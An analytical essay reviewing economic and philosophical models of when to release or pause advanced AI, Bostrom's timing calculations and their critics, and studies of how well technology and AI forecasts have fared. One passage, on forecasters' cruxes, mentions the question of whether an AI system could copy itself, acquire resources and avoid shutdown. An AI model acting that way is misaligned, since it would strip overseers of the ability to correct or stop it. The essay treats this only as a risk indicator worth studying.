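They also write that, with hindsight, the 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause large AI experiments "seems premature" because more powerful systems haven't caused significant harm and have taught people a great deal. The lessons from scaling are relevant evidence. The absence of harm is weaker evidence about whether the letter was right at the time, because in their own model a bad gamble can turn out well. Judging the letter would require estimating how much danger people could reasonably have seen in 2023.

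### Testing before release

A regulator can also require a company to release a system to a few users first. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer who decides how many people may use a new AI system in the first period. This limited release may reveal the system's harms, and the developer then either releases it to everyone or withdraws it.

The chance of learning something from a test depends on the number of users. If it takes κ users to learn something with certainty, a test with *n* users succeeds with probability (*n*/κ)^α, where α is between 0 and 1. A lower α makes a small test more likely to succeed. For example, if κ is a million and the test has 10,000 users, the chance of success is 10% when α is 0.5 and about 63% when α is 0.1.

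If the expected harms are small, the best policy is to release the system to everyone immediately. If they outweigh the expected benefits of full release, the best policy is a limited test, whose size depends on how the value of the information it provides compares with the expected harm to the public. Without intervention, developers test on too many people or skip the test, because they ignore most of the harm to others and tend to be optimistic about it.

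Guerreiro and colleagues show that taxes, which economists often recommend for this kind of problem, fail when developers and the government disagree about the danger and the government can't observe what developers believe. If developers must pay for harm after it happens, the optimists expect to pay little, so they release too much. A tax in advance could correct for their optimism, but the government would have to know how optimistic each developer was, and developers could claim to be worried in order to pay less.

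The proposed solution is approval in two stages. The regulator first decides whether a system needs testing, and then uses the results to decide whether the developer may release it. This gives the best outcome by the regulator's own estimate of the danger, without requiring the regulator to know what the developer thinks. It also resembles existing practice. In 2015 Britain's financial regulator introduced "sandboxes", in which firms try new products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since followed. Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 is a voluntary example from AI.

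Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that some testing is always worthwhile when full release looks too risky. This follows from the shape of their learning curve. Because α is below 1, the first few testers add a lot of information for very little expected harm. Guerreiro and colleagues also leave out the fixed costs of running a test. If there are such costs, or if a technology's harms appear only after millions of people have used it, a small test might not be worth running.

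They also assume that the developer can withdraw the system and that it does no further harm once withdrawn. This is realistic for a chatbot that runs on a company's own computers, but not for a system that anyone can download, because people will keep copies. The model allows for harms that emerge only in the long run, but a test has to give some sign of them in time for the regulator to act. In the model, harm to outsiders is proportional to the number of users, so a limited test can't cause a disaster for everyone.

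### What a model can settle

These models can help show which unknowns matter to a decision. If people learn nothing from waiting alone in the two-period example, and only the size of the harm varies, adopting at once is best when the harm is below 40, a contained trial is best when it is between 40 and 840, and never adopting is best above that. People whose estimates of the harm differed twentyfold could therefore still agree to run the trial. But two people who agreed that the harm was 100 would recommend opposite policies if one thought the trial was safely contained and the other thought it could cause the full harm. Investigating containment would help them more than arguing about the size of the harm.

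The models also provide counterexamples to general claims. The possibility of irreversible harm doesn't justify waiting when only use can reveal the harm and a small trial is safe. The argument that we should go ahead because we learn by doing fails if research can find the harm first, or if a trial might not stay small. These counterexamples work even if the models' invented numbers are inaccurate, because one coherent case is enough to show that a conclusion doesn't follow from uncertainty alone.

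Models can't show which of these cases a real technology belongs to, because that depends on facts about the technology, such as whether it can copy itself, how long its harms take to appear and whether tests can detect them. The same technology may also belong to different cases for different harms. Researchers might be able to test in a laboratory whether an AI system will help someone make a weapon, but its effects on education would emerge only in schools.

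The models do not remove the difficulty of deep uncertainty either. Each model starts with a list of possible states, usually "good" and "harmful", and assigns a probability to each. Acemoglu and Lensman chose their 20% chance of disaster by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser disasters as well. That is a sensible way to illustrate a model, but it is little help to someone who doubts that the experts' estimates mean anything. A trial designed to detect one danger may also miss another that nobody listed.

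Most of these models also measure a technology's benefits and harms in units of output or utility, so a large enough gain can make up for any loss. This works less well when the possible loss is everyone's life, or when some people will die because a treatment arrives late. In separate models, economists weigh the risk of extinction against longer lives, and the results depend heavily on how much people value extra consumption compared with extra years of life.

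## Models that weigh the cost of delay against the risk of catastrophe

If a technology might kill everyone but might also save people who would otherwise die, both developing it quickly and delaying it can lead to deaths. The models of learning mostly don't compare these risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared them twice, favouring caution in 2003 and mostly speed in 2026, mainly because he counted different people's lives each time.

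### Counting everyone who might ever live

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives humanity loses by being slow to settle other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about ten trillion stars. If an average star could support ten billion people, humanity would lose more than ten trillion potential lives with each second of delay.

Bostrom argued against developing technology as fast as possible. Like Tomasik, he reasoned that a short delay loses only a tiny share of a future lasting billions of years, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, since 10 million years is 1% of just one billion.

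The argument supports very long delays only if they reduce the risk, and it doesn't support a permanent delay. Bostrom's term *existential risk* covers extinction and anything else that would permanently and drastically limit humanity's potential, so giving up the technology for good could itself be an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom also considered people who hold a *person-affecting view*, on which our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. They have to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the danger that people will die of old age before the benefits arrive. He thought this should lead them to emphasize speed more, but he didn't calculate how much.

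### Counting only people now alive

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) weighs the harm from delaying superintelligence against the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom compares building it to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will certainly die of the disease without treatment. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which critics often use. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects superintelligence to be able to cure disease and reverse ageing.

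His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it:

- Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average.
- If the launch succeeds, everyone has the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, and so can expect to live about 1,400 more years.
- If it fails, everyone dies at once.

If *x* is the chance of failure, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

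Bostrom then considers waiting while researchers make the technology safer. He assumes that people die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year before the launch, which matches a life expectancy of 40 years, and that safety work reduces the risk by the same fraction each year. A yearly cut of 10%, for example, lowers a 20% risk to 18% in the first year. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

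| Yearly cut in the risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

When the starting risk is high, the longest waits are justified if safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very slowly, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and if it improves very fast, a short wait is enough.

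These results assume that a year of life a thousand years from now is worth as much as next year. If people discount future years by 3% annually, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about 33 years today, and the 40 they could otherwise expect are worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the simple model then falls from 97% to about 44%. With a starting risk of 50% and yearly progress of 1%, the best policy changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years. But if life after a successful launch would also be twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again. So people who agree about every danger can still reach answers decades apart because they value distant years differently.

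### When another year's wait is worth it

A simple rule lies behind these waiting times. Let *P* be the chance of catastrophe if society launches now and *m* the share of people who die each year. Suppose another year of safety work would lower *P* by *d*. For people now alive:

- Launching now gives them a 1 − *P* chance of reaching the benefits.
- Waiting a year gives them a (1 − *m*)(1 − *P* + *d*) chance, because they must first survive the year.
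- Waiting is therefore better if (1 − *m*)(1 − *P* + *d*) is more than 1 − *P*.
- Since *m* is small, this is very nearly the condition that *d* is more than *m*(1 − *P*).

About 0.8% of the world's population dies each year. If the risk of catastrophe, *P*, is 20%, waiting another year is justified only if it lowers *P* by more than 0.8% × (1 − *P*), or 0.64 percentage points. The wait is justified if a year's work would cut the risk from 20% to 19%, but not if it would cut the risk only to 19.5%. The death rate is multiplied by 1 − *P* because people who die during the wait lose the benefits only if the launch would have succeeded.

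Bostrom's formula gives the same rule with a small correction for the year people live through while waiting, which lowers the required reduction by about 0.07 points.

The death rate Bostrom assumes makes a much bigger difference. A constant 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan, but it results in about three times too many deaths in the first few years, because most people now alive are young or middle-aged. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day works out at about 0.8% a year. If his formula uses that rate, with a starting risk of 20% and yearly progress of 10%, the best wait is nearly 11 years instead of 8 months. The true answer would be somewhat shorter, because death rates will rise as people age, but still much longer than 8 months.

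The rule's result also depends on a person's age and health. An 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying this year should agree to wait a year only if that lowers the risk of catastrophe by at least about 4 percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so by his full formula any reduction in risk justifies waiting another year. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier launch, and he argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the best wait for society as a whole.

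### How future generations change the rule

For someone who counts all future people, deaths from old age during the wait matter much less, because humanity carries on. The main losses from waiting are the chance that something else destroys humanity first and the small part of the future that passes before the benefits arrive. The rule is the same, except that a different rate replaces *m*. The table assumes that *P* starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The 0.1% chance of extinction from other causes is invented, and the last row assumes a future of a billion years.

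| What waiting a year loses | Fall in *P* needed to justify the next year | Best total wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of people now alive | 2 points | 8 months |
| 0.8% of people now alive | 0.64 points | About 11 years |
| A 0.1% chance of humanity's whole future | 0.08 points | About 29 years |
| One billionth of humanity's future | 0.00000008 points | About 160 years |

The first two waits include the small correction for the year people live through. The last wait is hard to take literally, since it assumes that researchers could keep cutting the risk by a tenth every year until it was about one in a hundred million. Even that wait is finite, and in this model someone who counts every future generation has no reason to keep waiting once safety work stops reducing the risk.

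People can give future generations some weight without counting them equally with the living, and even a fairly small weight can make a large difference to the best launch date. One reader of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an extinction risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best launch date moved from 8 months away to 11 years away. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, but the risk of extinction at launch fell from about 19% to about 6%.

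### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom's more detailed models divide the wait into two phases. The first lasts until developers can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. The second is a deliberate pause before full deployment. He expects safety work to go fastest at the start of the pause, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it to help them. This is a form of learning by doing that requires building the system but not releasing it.

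In one scenario, AGI is five years away and safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. Once AGI arrives, the rate rises to 70% a year for about four months, then falls to 25% a year for the following year and slows further after that. Safety work therefore reduces the risk by about 23% over the five years before AGI and by nearly half in the first 16 months after it.

If the risk would be 20% without further safety work, the best pause in this scenario is about nine months. If people could also choose when AGI arrives, the best policy would be to skip the five years of slow progress, build AGI immediately and then pause for 16 months. Bostrom calls this policy "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

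Bostrom's advice to hurry depends on his assumption about when safety work is most productive. If researchers would learn nearly as much from weaker systems, there would be less reason to rush to AGI. The policy also requires developers to stop just when they would lose the most by stopping. He recognises this problem. A leading developer could use up its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, but he thinks current leads amount to only a few months.

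Bostrom also thinks it could make sense to wait 50 years if medical advances made without superintelligence greatly slowed ageing, because most people now alive could then expect to live that long. Several readers complained that he never estimated how likely this was. I think the complaint is fair, since the surgery comparison assumes that the patient has no other treatment. In reply, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile.

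He also warns that a badly made pause could do more harm than good, for several reasons:

- People might pause too early, decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.
- Work might move to secret projects, the military or less careful countries.
- Better chips and algorithms might accumulate during the pause, so that AI advances more suddenly when it ends.
- Governments might build oppressive institutions to enforce the pause.
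- A temporary pause might become permanent.

These dangers are plausible, but assessing them requires forecasting politics, and Bostrom doesn't include them in his calculations. His models therefore show how long a pause should last if it works as intended. He says the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### Trading extinction risk for growth

Going faster could make people rich sooner as well as help them escape death. Bostrom summarises a model from "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), by the economist Charles Jones. A planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

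An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose running the AI raises consumption by 8% a year and carries a 1% yearly chance of extinction, and that the growth and the risk both stop when the planner turns it off. Suppose also that people value a year of life at five times what they now consume in a year. As in Gollier and colleagues' model, γ measures the curvature of utility, so a higher γ means extra consumption matters less to people who already have a lot.

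| γ | Best time to run the AI | Total risk of extinction | Consumption at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 years | 31% | 20 times today's |
| 2 | 5 years | 5% | 1.5 times today's |
| 3 | 2.7 years | 3% | 1.2 times today's |

The planner should stop when the utility from another year's growth no longer makes up for a 1% chance of losing everything. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so growth stays worth the risk for a long time. When γ is 2, utility has a ceiling, and no amount of consumption could make a year of life more than 20% better than it is now, so growth soon stops being worth the risk. Two planners who expect the same growth and the same danger but use different values of γ could therefore accept total risks that differ by a factor of six.

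Jones also found that the planner should accept a much greater total risk if AI makes people live longer. The extra consumption in the table adds to what people already have that year, while a longer life gives them whole new years to enjoy. If people value later years as much as earlier ones, doubling their remaining lifespan is worth a risk of up to 50%, whatever γ is.

Most people wouldn't take that bet. Bostrom points out that few would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He accounts for this by giving extra years less value as lives get longer, using estimates from health economics. Under his middle estimate, people would refuse the coin toss, but in the simple comparison between 40 and 1,400 years they should still accept a risk of up to about 93%. The estimates come from studies of ordinary lifespans, so applying them to lives lasting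 centuries is a big step.

Economic growth might also reduce danger. Jones argued in 2016, in work that Bostrom also summarises, that richer societies have reason to spend more on safety because an extra year of life becomes more valuable to them relative to extra consumption. Aschenbrenner built on this in 2020 to argue that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could then improve the chance of survival by shortening this period, even if it raised the risk for a while. This is another reason *P* might not fall just because people wait.

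### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that the position Bostrom's paper supports is abhorrent. He objects, among other things, that the paper leaves out future generations. Bostrom says he is setting them aside for later work, but Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom argue for recklessness and then disown the conclusion. He fears that policymakers will take the calculation as a guide.

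Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives, but he thinks the effects roughly cancel because concern for grandchildren favours a later launch and concern for grandparents an earlier one. This leaves out people who want humanity to continue after they die. Häggström suspects that most ordinary people would not accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

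Häggström's third objection is that a patient chooses whether to have surgery, while a few developers could take the risk on everyone's behalf. He thinks they should first have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This seems to me the strongest objection to the surgery comparison because it applies even if Bostrom's arithmetic is right, although it doesn't settle what the majority should choose.

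Bostrom answered similar criticisms from readers of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit called the paper's combination of views impoverished and predicted that people would quote it as a general case for acceleration. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting view was correct, but that it could be part of a more complex view whose parts were worth studying separately. He responded to the question of who decides by saying that a patient can make the final decision and still want an analysis of the options.

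Another critic pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on a remote chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. I think the critic is right. Governments that plan for nuclear waste to stay buried for centuries care about people who don't exist yet, even if they care more about current voters.

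Another objection uses one of Bostrom's footnotes, which allows *P* to stand for the share of humanity that dies. His simple model then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Most people would be horrified by an offer to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, even though it is better in one respect than a 97% chance of extinction, because humanity would survive.

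Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop. That difference might explain part of why the lottery seems horrifying, but the model still can't account for what is especially bad about everyone dying.

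### If nobody knows the risk

Experts' estimates of *P* vary enormously, and there are fewer estimates of how much a year of safety work would reduce it. Someone who thinks neither number can be known may therefore see little use in this analysis, but the stopping rule gives some limits that don't require both.

If only people now alive count, the required reduction is never more than 0.8 percentage points a year, because 1 − *P* can't exceed 1. So anyone with good reason to think that another year would lower the risk by a full point should wait, even if they don't know whether the total risk is 5% or 50%. Such reasons may be hard to find, though. If safety work reduces the risk by a certain fraction each year, people need some idea of *P* to know how many points that is. A yearly cut of 10% lowers the risk by 5 points when *P* is 50%, but by only half a point when *P* is 5%, which is too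 little to justify waiting.

For people now alive, the total delay worth accepting also has a limit, even if waiting would eventually remove the danger altogether. The limit is roughly the time in which a share *P* of them would die. At a death rate of 0.8% a year, that is about 6 years if *P* is 5% and 28 years if *P* is 20%, and less in practice because death rates rise with age. Someone who cares only about people now alive therefore can't support maximal slowing unless they think the danger is very high, though concern for all future generations can justify much longer delays as long as the danger keeps falling.

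Bostrom also models uncertainty about *P*. He considers seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, and assumes people can learn about the risk from safety tests, which dangerous systems usually fail. People then do best by using the test results to decide when to launch, instead of fixing a date in advance. In a scenario where AGI already exists, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from about 23% to 21%.

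The result depends on how the possibilities are listed, as does Alexander's 50% for total uncertainty. The seven levels average 50%, and a list with more low numbers would have lowered the average and probably led to an earlier launch.

The models are least helpful to people who don't know whether delay would lower *P*. In his formula, Bostrom assumes that safety improves with time, but a delay could increase the danger by letting less careful developers take the lead. Suppose *P* is 20% and someone thinks a year's delay is equally likely to lower it by 2 percentage points or raise it by 1. The expected reduction is half a point. That is slightly too little to justify the delay if only people now alive count. If humanity's whole future counts, and the yearly chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1%, it is about six times what is needed.

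## How well technologies and their harms have been predicted

Bostrom's and the economists' models all need forecasts of how dangerous a technology will be, how quickly research will make it safer and what rivals will do in the meantime. Maximal slowing and the anti-steering view share the premise that people are bad at such forecasts, and Cowen thinks nobody is good at them. Several researchers have tested this premise by counting how many old forecasts came true.

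### Scoring old forecasts

The Tauri Group, an American consultancy, studied the accuracy of past technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared nine features of forecasts and found that only two made a significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts that extended numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion, and forecasts about the near future were more accurate than distant ones. Experts were best at judging whether something would happen, while numerical methods predicted the timing most accurately.

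That study used 310 forecasts, and in a 2012 follow-up the analysts could check only 1,055 of the 2,279 they started with, according to New Space Economy's *Bryce Tech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). The results therefore describe forecasts that were clear enough to check, which may not be typical.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, examined predictions made at least ten years ahead in 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. A forecast counted as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted date. For example, a 1990 forecast of an event in 2000 counted as correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Of the 435 forecasts that Mullins could check, 152 (35%) were correct by this standard.

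| Forecasts | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| About technology | 47 of 128 | 37% |
| About population | 56 of 135 | 41% |
| About the economy | 17 of 91 | 19% |
| From numerical trends | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| From expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% |
| 10 years ahead | 16 of 47 | 34% |
| More than 20 years ahead | 94 of 260 | 36% |

Surprisingly, the longest forecasts did as well as the ten-year ones, partly because the scoring rule allows a ten-year forecast to miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast to miss by nine.

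Mullins estimated that random guesses would have scored 21% and concluded that every method beat guessing. But expert opinion scored slightly below 21%, and the statistical test could only show that a method did worse than guessing. The table also doesn't show that experts in general are poor forecasters, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report.

In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, describes further problems with it. Mullins treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast correctly described how NASA's deep-space antennas would be arranged in 1985, but Mullins counted it as a miss because they had been arranged that way since 1972. Another forecast, that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, has no date of first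 occurrence. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the results.

He also thinks most long-range forecasts are hard to learn from, however carefully someone scores them. Many are too vague, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Few forecasters expected anyone to check their predictions, and they seldom said how confident they were, so a wild guess counts the same as a near certainty. There is usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, and a forecaster can score well by predicting only easy things.

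Hit rates also vary widely between fields. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reports that fewer than half arrived in time, but about 80% of those in computing and communication did. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, though they couldn't tell why from their data. One plausible reason is that computer chips improved at a steady rate for decades, which gave forecasters a trend to extend.

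It is less clear whether forecasters tend to expect things too soon. *Futurism's Track Record* gives an impression, based on reading many old predictions, that futurists were often right about what would be possible but too optimistic about dates. Mullins found that long-term forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. But that comparison includes only events that eventually happened, leaving out 187 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis. Many of those 187 were probably too optimistic, so the two sources may not conflict.

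### Forecasts over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by writing precise questions in advance and asking for probabilities. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and well-informed generalists which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which national borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2022).

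The *Brier score* is the squared gap between a forecast and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, the specialists averaged a Brier score of 0.034 and the generalists 0.057. On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the generalists 0.092, so expertise gave no advantage. Errors grew with time on both subjects, but two and a half times as fast for borders.

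The nuclear specialists remained good at telling likely cases from unlikely ones even 25 years ahead. According to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, they scored 0.97 on AUC, the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a country that acquired nuclear weapons than to one that didn't. The generalists scored 0.89, and random guessing would score 0.5.

These results come from very few people and events. Only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were nuclear specialists, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status. Tetlock and colleagues found that the specialists' advantage would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war before 2022, and would have grown if Iran had built a bomb. Still, the study is a counterexample to the claim that nobody can make useful forecasts decades ahead. Its subject suits long-range forecasting,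 because countries take years to build a bomb and often leave signs that they are trying.

Tetlock and colleagues found that nuclear specialists overestimated how far nuclear weapons would spread, but by less than the other group of forecasters did. The team had expected the specialists to exaggerate the danger, since alarm makes their field seem important. Both groups underestimated how common border changes would be.

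### Forecasts about AI

The largest test of forecasts about AI, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, began in June 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it brought together specialists in various dangers to humanity and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the 169 participants had assigned to what AI later achieved.

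| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI every time, the superforecasters by more. Professional forecasters also underestimated AI in an earlier contest, which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt arranged in 2021. They predicted that the best score any system would reach on the MATH benchmark by June 2022 would be 12.7%, but the best system scored 50.3%.

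The error also affects forecasts of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 forecasters about the risk that AI would help someone start an epidemic. Most of the experts expected AI to reach one critical level of ability only after 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025. A regulator who relied on their forecasts would have expected at least five more years to prepare.

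The tournament's participants, though, overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by 2024. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes, and the superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high and the specialists' 60 times too high. So people can't correct their forecasts simply by assuming that technology always arrives sooner than expected.

Some public predictions about AI have also been too bold. In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted one success among five well-known predictions that had come due. The failures included claims that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for the attention they drew can't establish how often such predictions fail, but they show that people have overestimated AI as well as underestimated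 it.

Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow trends or unlikely events, which suit such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecast, but still did not beat extending the trend. A study of about a million settled questions across forecasting platforms found that collective forecasts usually matched how often events happened. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) adds that forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, which is a serious exception for people who want to forecast catastrophes.

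Estimates of when AI will match people at everything are less stable. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median date was 2061 in a survey of AI researchers published in 2018 and 2047 in a 2023 survey. The wording of the question affected the answer even more than the year of the survey. In the 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2047. They asked others when machines could fully automate every *occupation*, and the median answer was 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

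The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to reduce such problems by questioning the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and others about AI's abilities and effects. The panel's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a survey in which 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a small set of famous problems in mathematics. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the first time that panel members revised an answer they had given in the summer of 2025, so researchers can see who changes their mind as evidence arrives.

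### Why discussion doesn't settle the danger

Better forecasts of what AI can do have not produced agreement about whether it will be disastrous. In the 2022 tournament, the median specialist gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it a 0.38% chance, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely moved either group, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

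The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the questions settled so far and their beliefs about long-run dangers, so their accuracy is little help in deciding whose view of those dangers to trust. The superforecasters made larger errors about AI progress, which is a reason to doubt their view of its speed. But someone who misjudged how soon AI would win a gold medal could still be right that people will control it.

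The institute also ran an intensive discussion among 22 superforecasters and specialists. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), divided them into a worried group, which gave a median 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and a sceptical group, which gave a median of 0.12%. Under the invented payoffs in the earlier tables, slow development was better if the chance of danger was above 5.6%, so the two groups would recommend opposite policies.

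The participants looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about the danger. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty.

The participants expected several years of evidence to leave most of the disagreement about AI's danger in place. If they were right, the case for pausing AI until experts agree is weaker. They might have been wrong, since they could consider only questions that occurred to them, and a serious accident could change minds faster than the answer to any question on their list. A pause could also help in other ways, such as giving researchers time to develop safeguards that both groups would welcome.

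The two groups agreed much more about the next thousand years. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would eventually cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. So much of their disagreement was about when and how badly things would go wrong. Many of the sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and that people would have time to react.

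### Warnings that people ignored

The best-known collection of cases on predicting harm is the European Environment Agency's report *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001). It examined 14 hazards, including asbestos, benzene and overfishing, and a second volume in 2013 added many more. In most cases somebody had noticed the harm decades before governments did much about it. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, described the damage that asbestos dust did to workers, but Britain didn't ban asbestos until 1999.

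Leaded petrol, one of the cases in the second volume, complicates Collingridge's example of the car. It had not been invented in 1908, so nobody could have foreseen its harms then. But in 1925, only a few years after its invention, public health experts warned an American government conference that lead from exhausts could poison people on a large scale. The industry argued that there was no proof of harm to the public, and sales went ahead. People had a good idea of the hazard while it was still fairly easy to control and did not act on it, so early ignorance was not the main obstacle.

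These cases count against the anti-steering view, but they only partly support slowing technologies as much as possible. Deane learned about asbestos by visiting factories that already used it. A government that listened to her could have protected workers long before 1999, even if it had foreseen nothing in 1890. The cases mostly show that it helps to watch for harm and respond quickly, which is closer to Collingridge's own advice than to delaying everything.

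The agency's choice of cases also limits what readers can learn from them. The editors picked hazards that scientists understood well enough for people to judge, in hindsight, how governments had handled them. A collection of warnings that turned out to be true can't be used to estimate what share of warnings are true. The editors knew this and looked for false alarms to include in the first volume, but found none that they considered robust enough.

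### Counting false alarms

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner took up the question in the 2013 volume. They collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms and checked each one. They counted a case as genuine if a government had acted against a supposed danger and later evidence showed that the action was unnecessary. Only four cases passed:

- the American campaign against swine flu in 1976
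- restrictions on saccharin, a sweetener
- restrictions on food irradiation
- measures against southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease.

Hansen and Tickner sorted the other 84 into several groups, including real dangers, cases on which scientists were still undecided, and supposed hazards that no government had ever regulated.

The 88 cases were not a sample of warnings, so they don't show that only 4 in 88 warnings are false. The definition of a false alarm also excludes wrong warnings that governments ignored. Undecided cases are neither false alarms nor true ones. Tickner was not a neutral judge, because he had taken part in the Wingspread conference, which produced the strong form of the precautionary principle.

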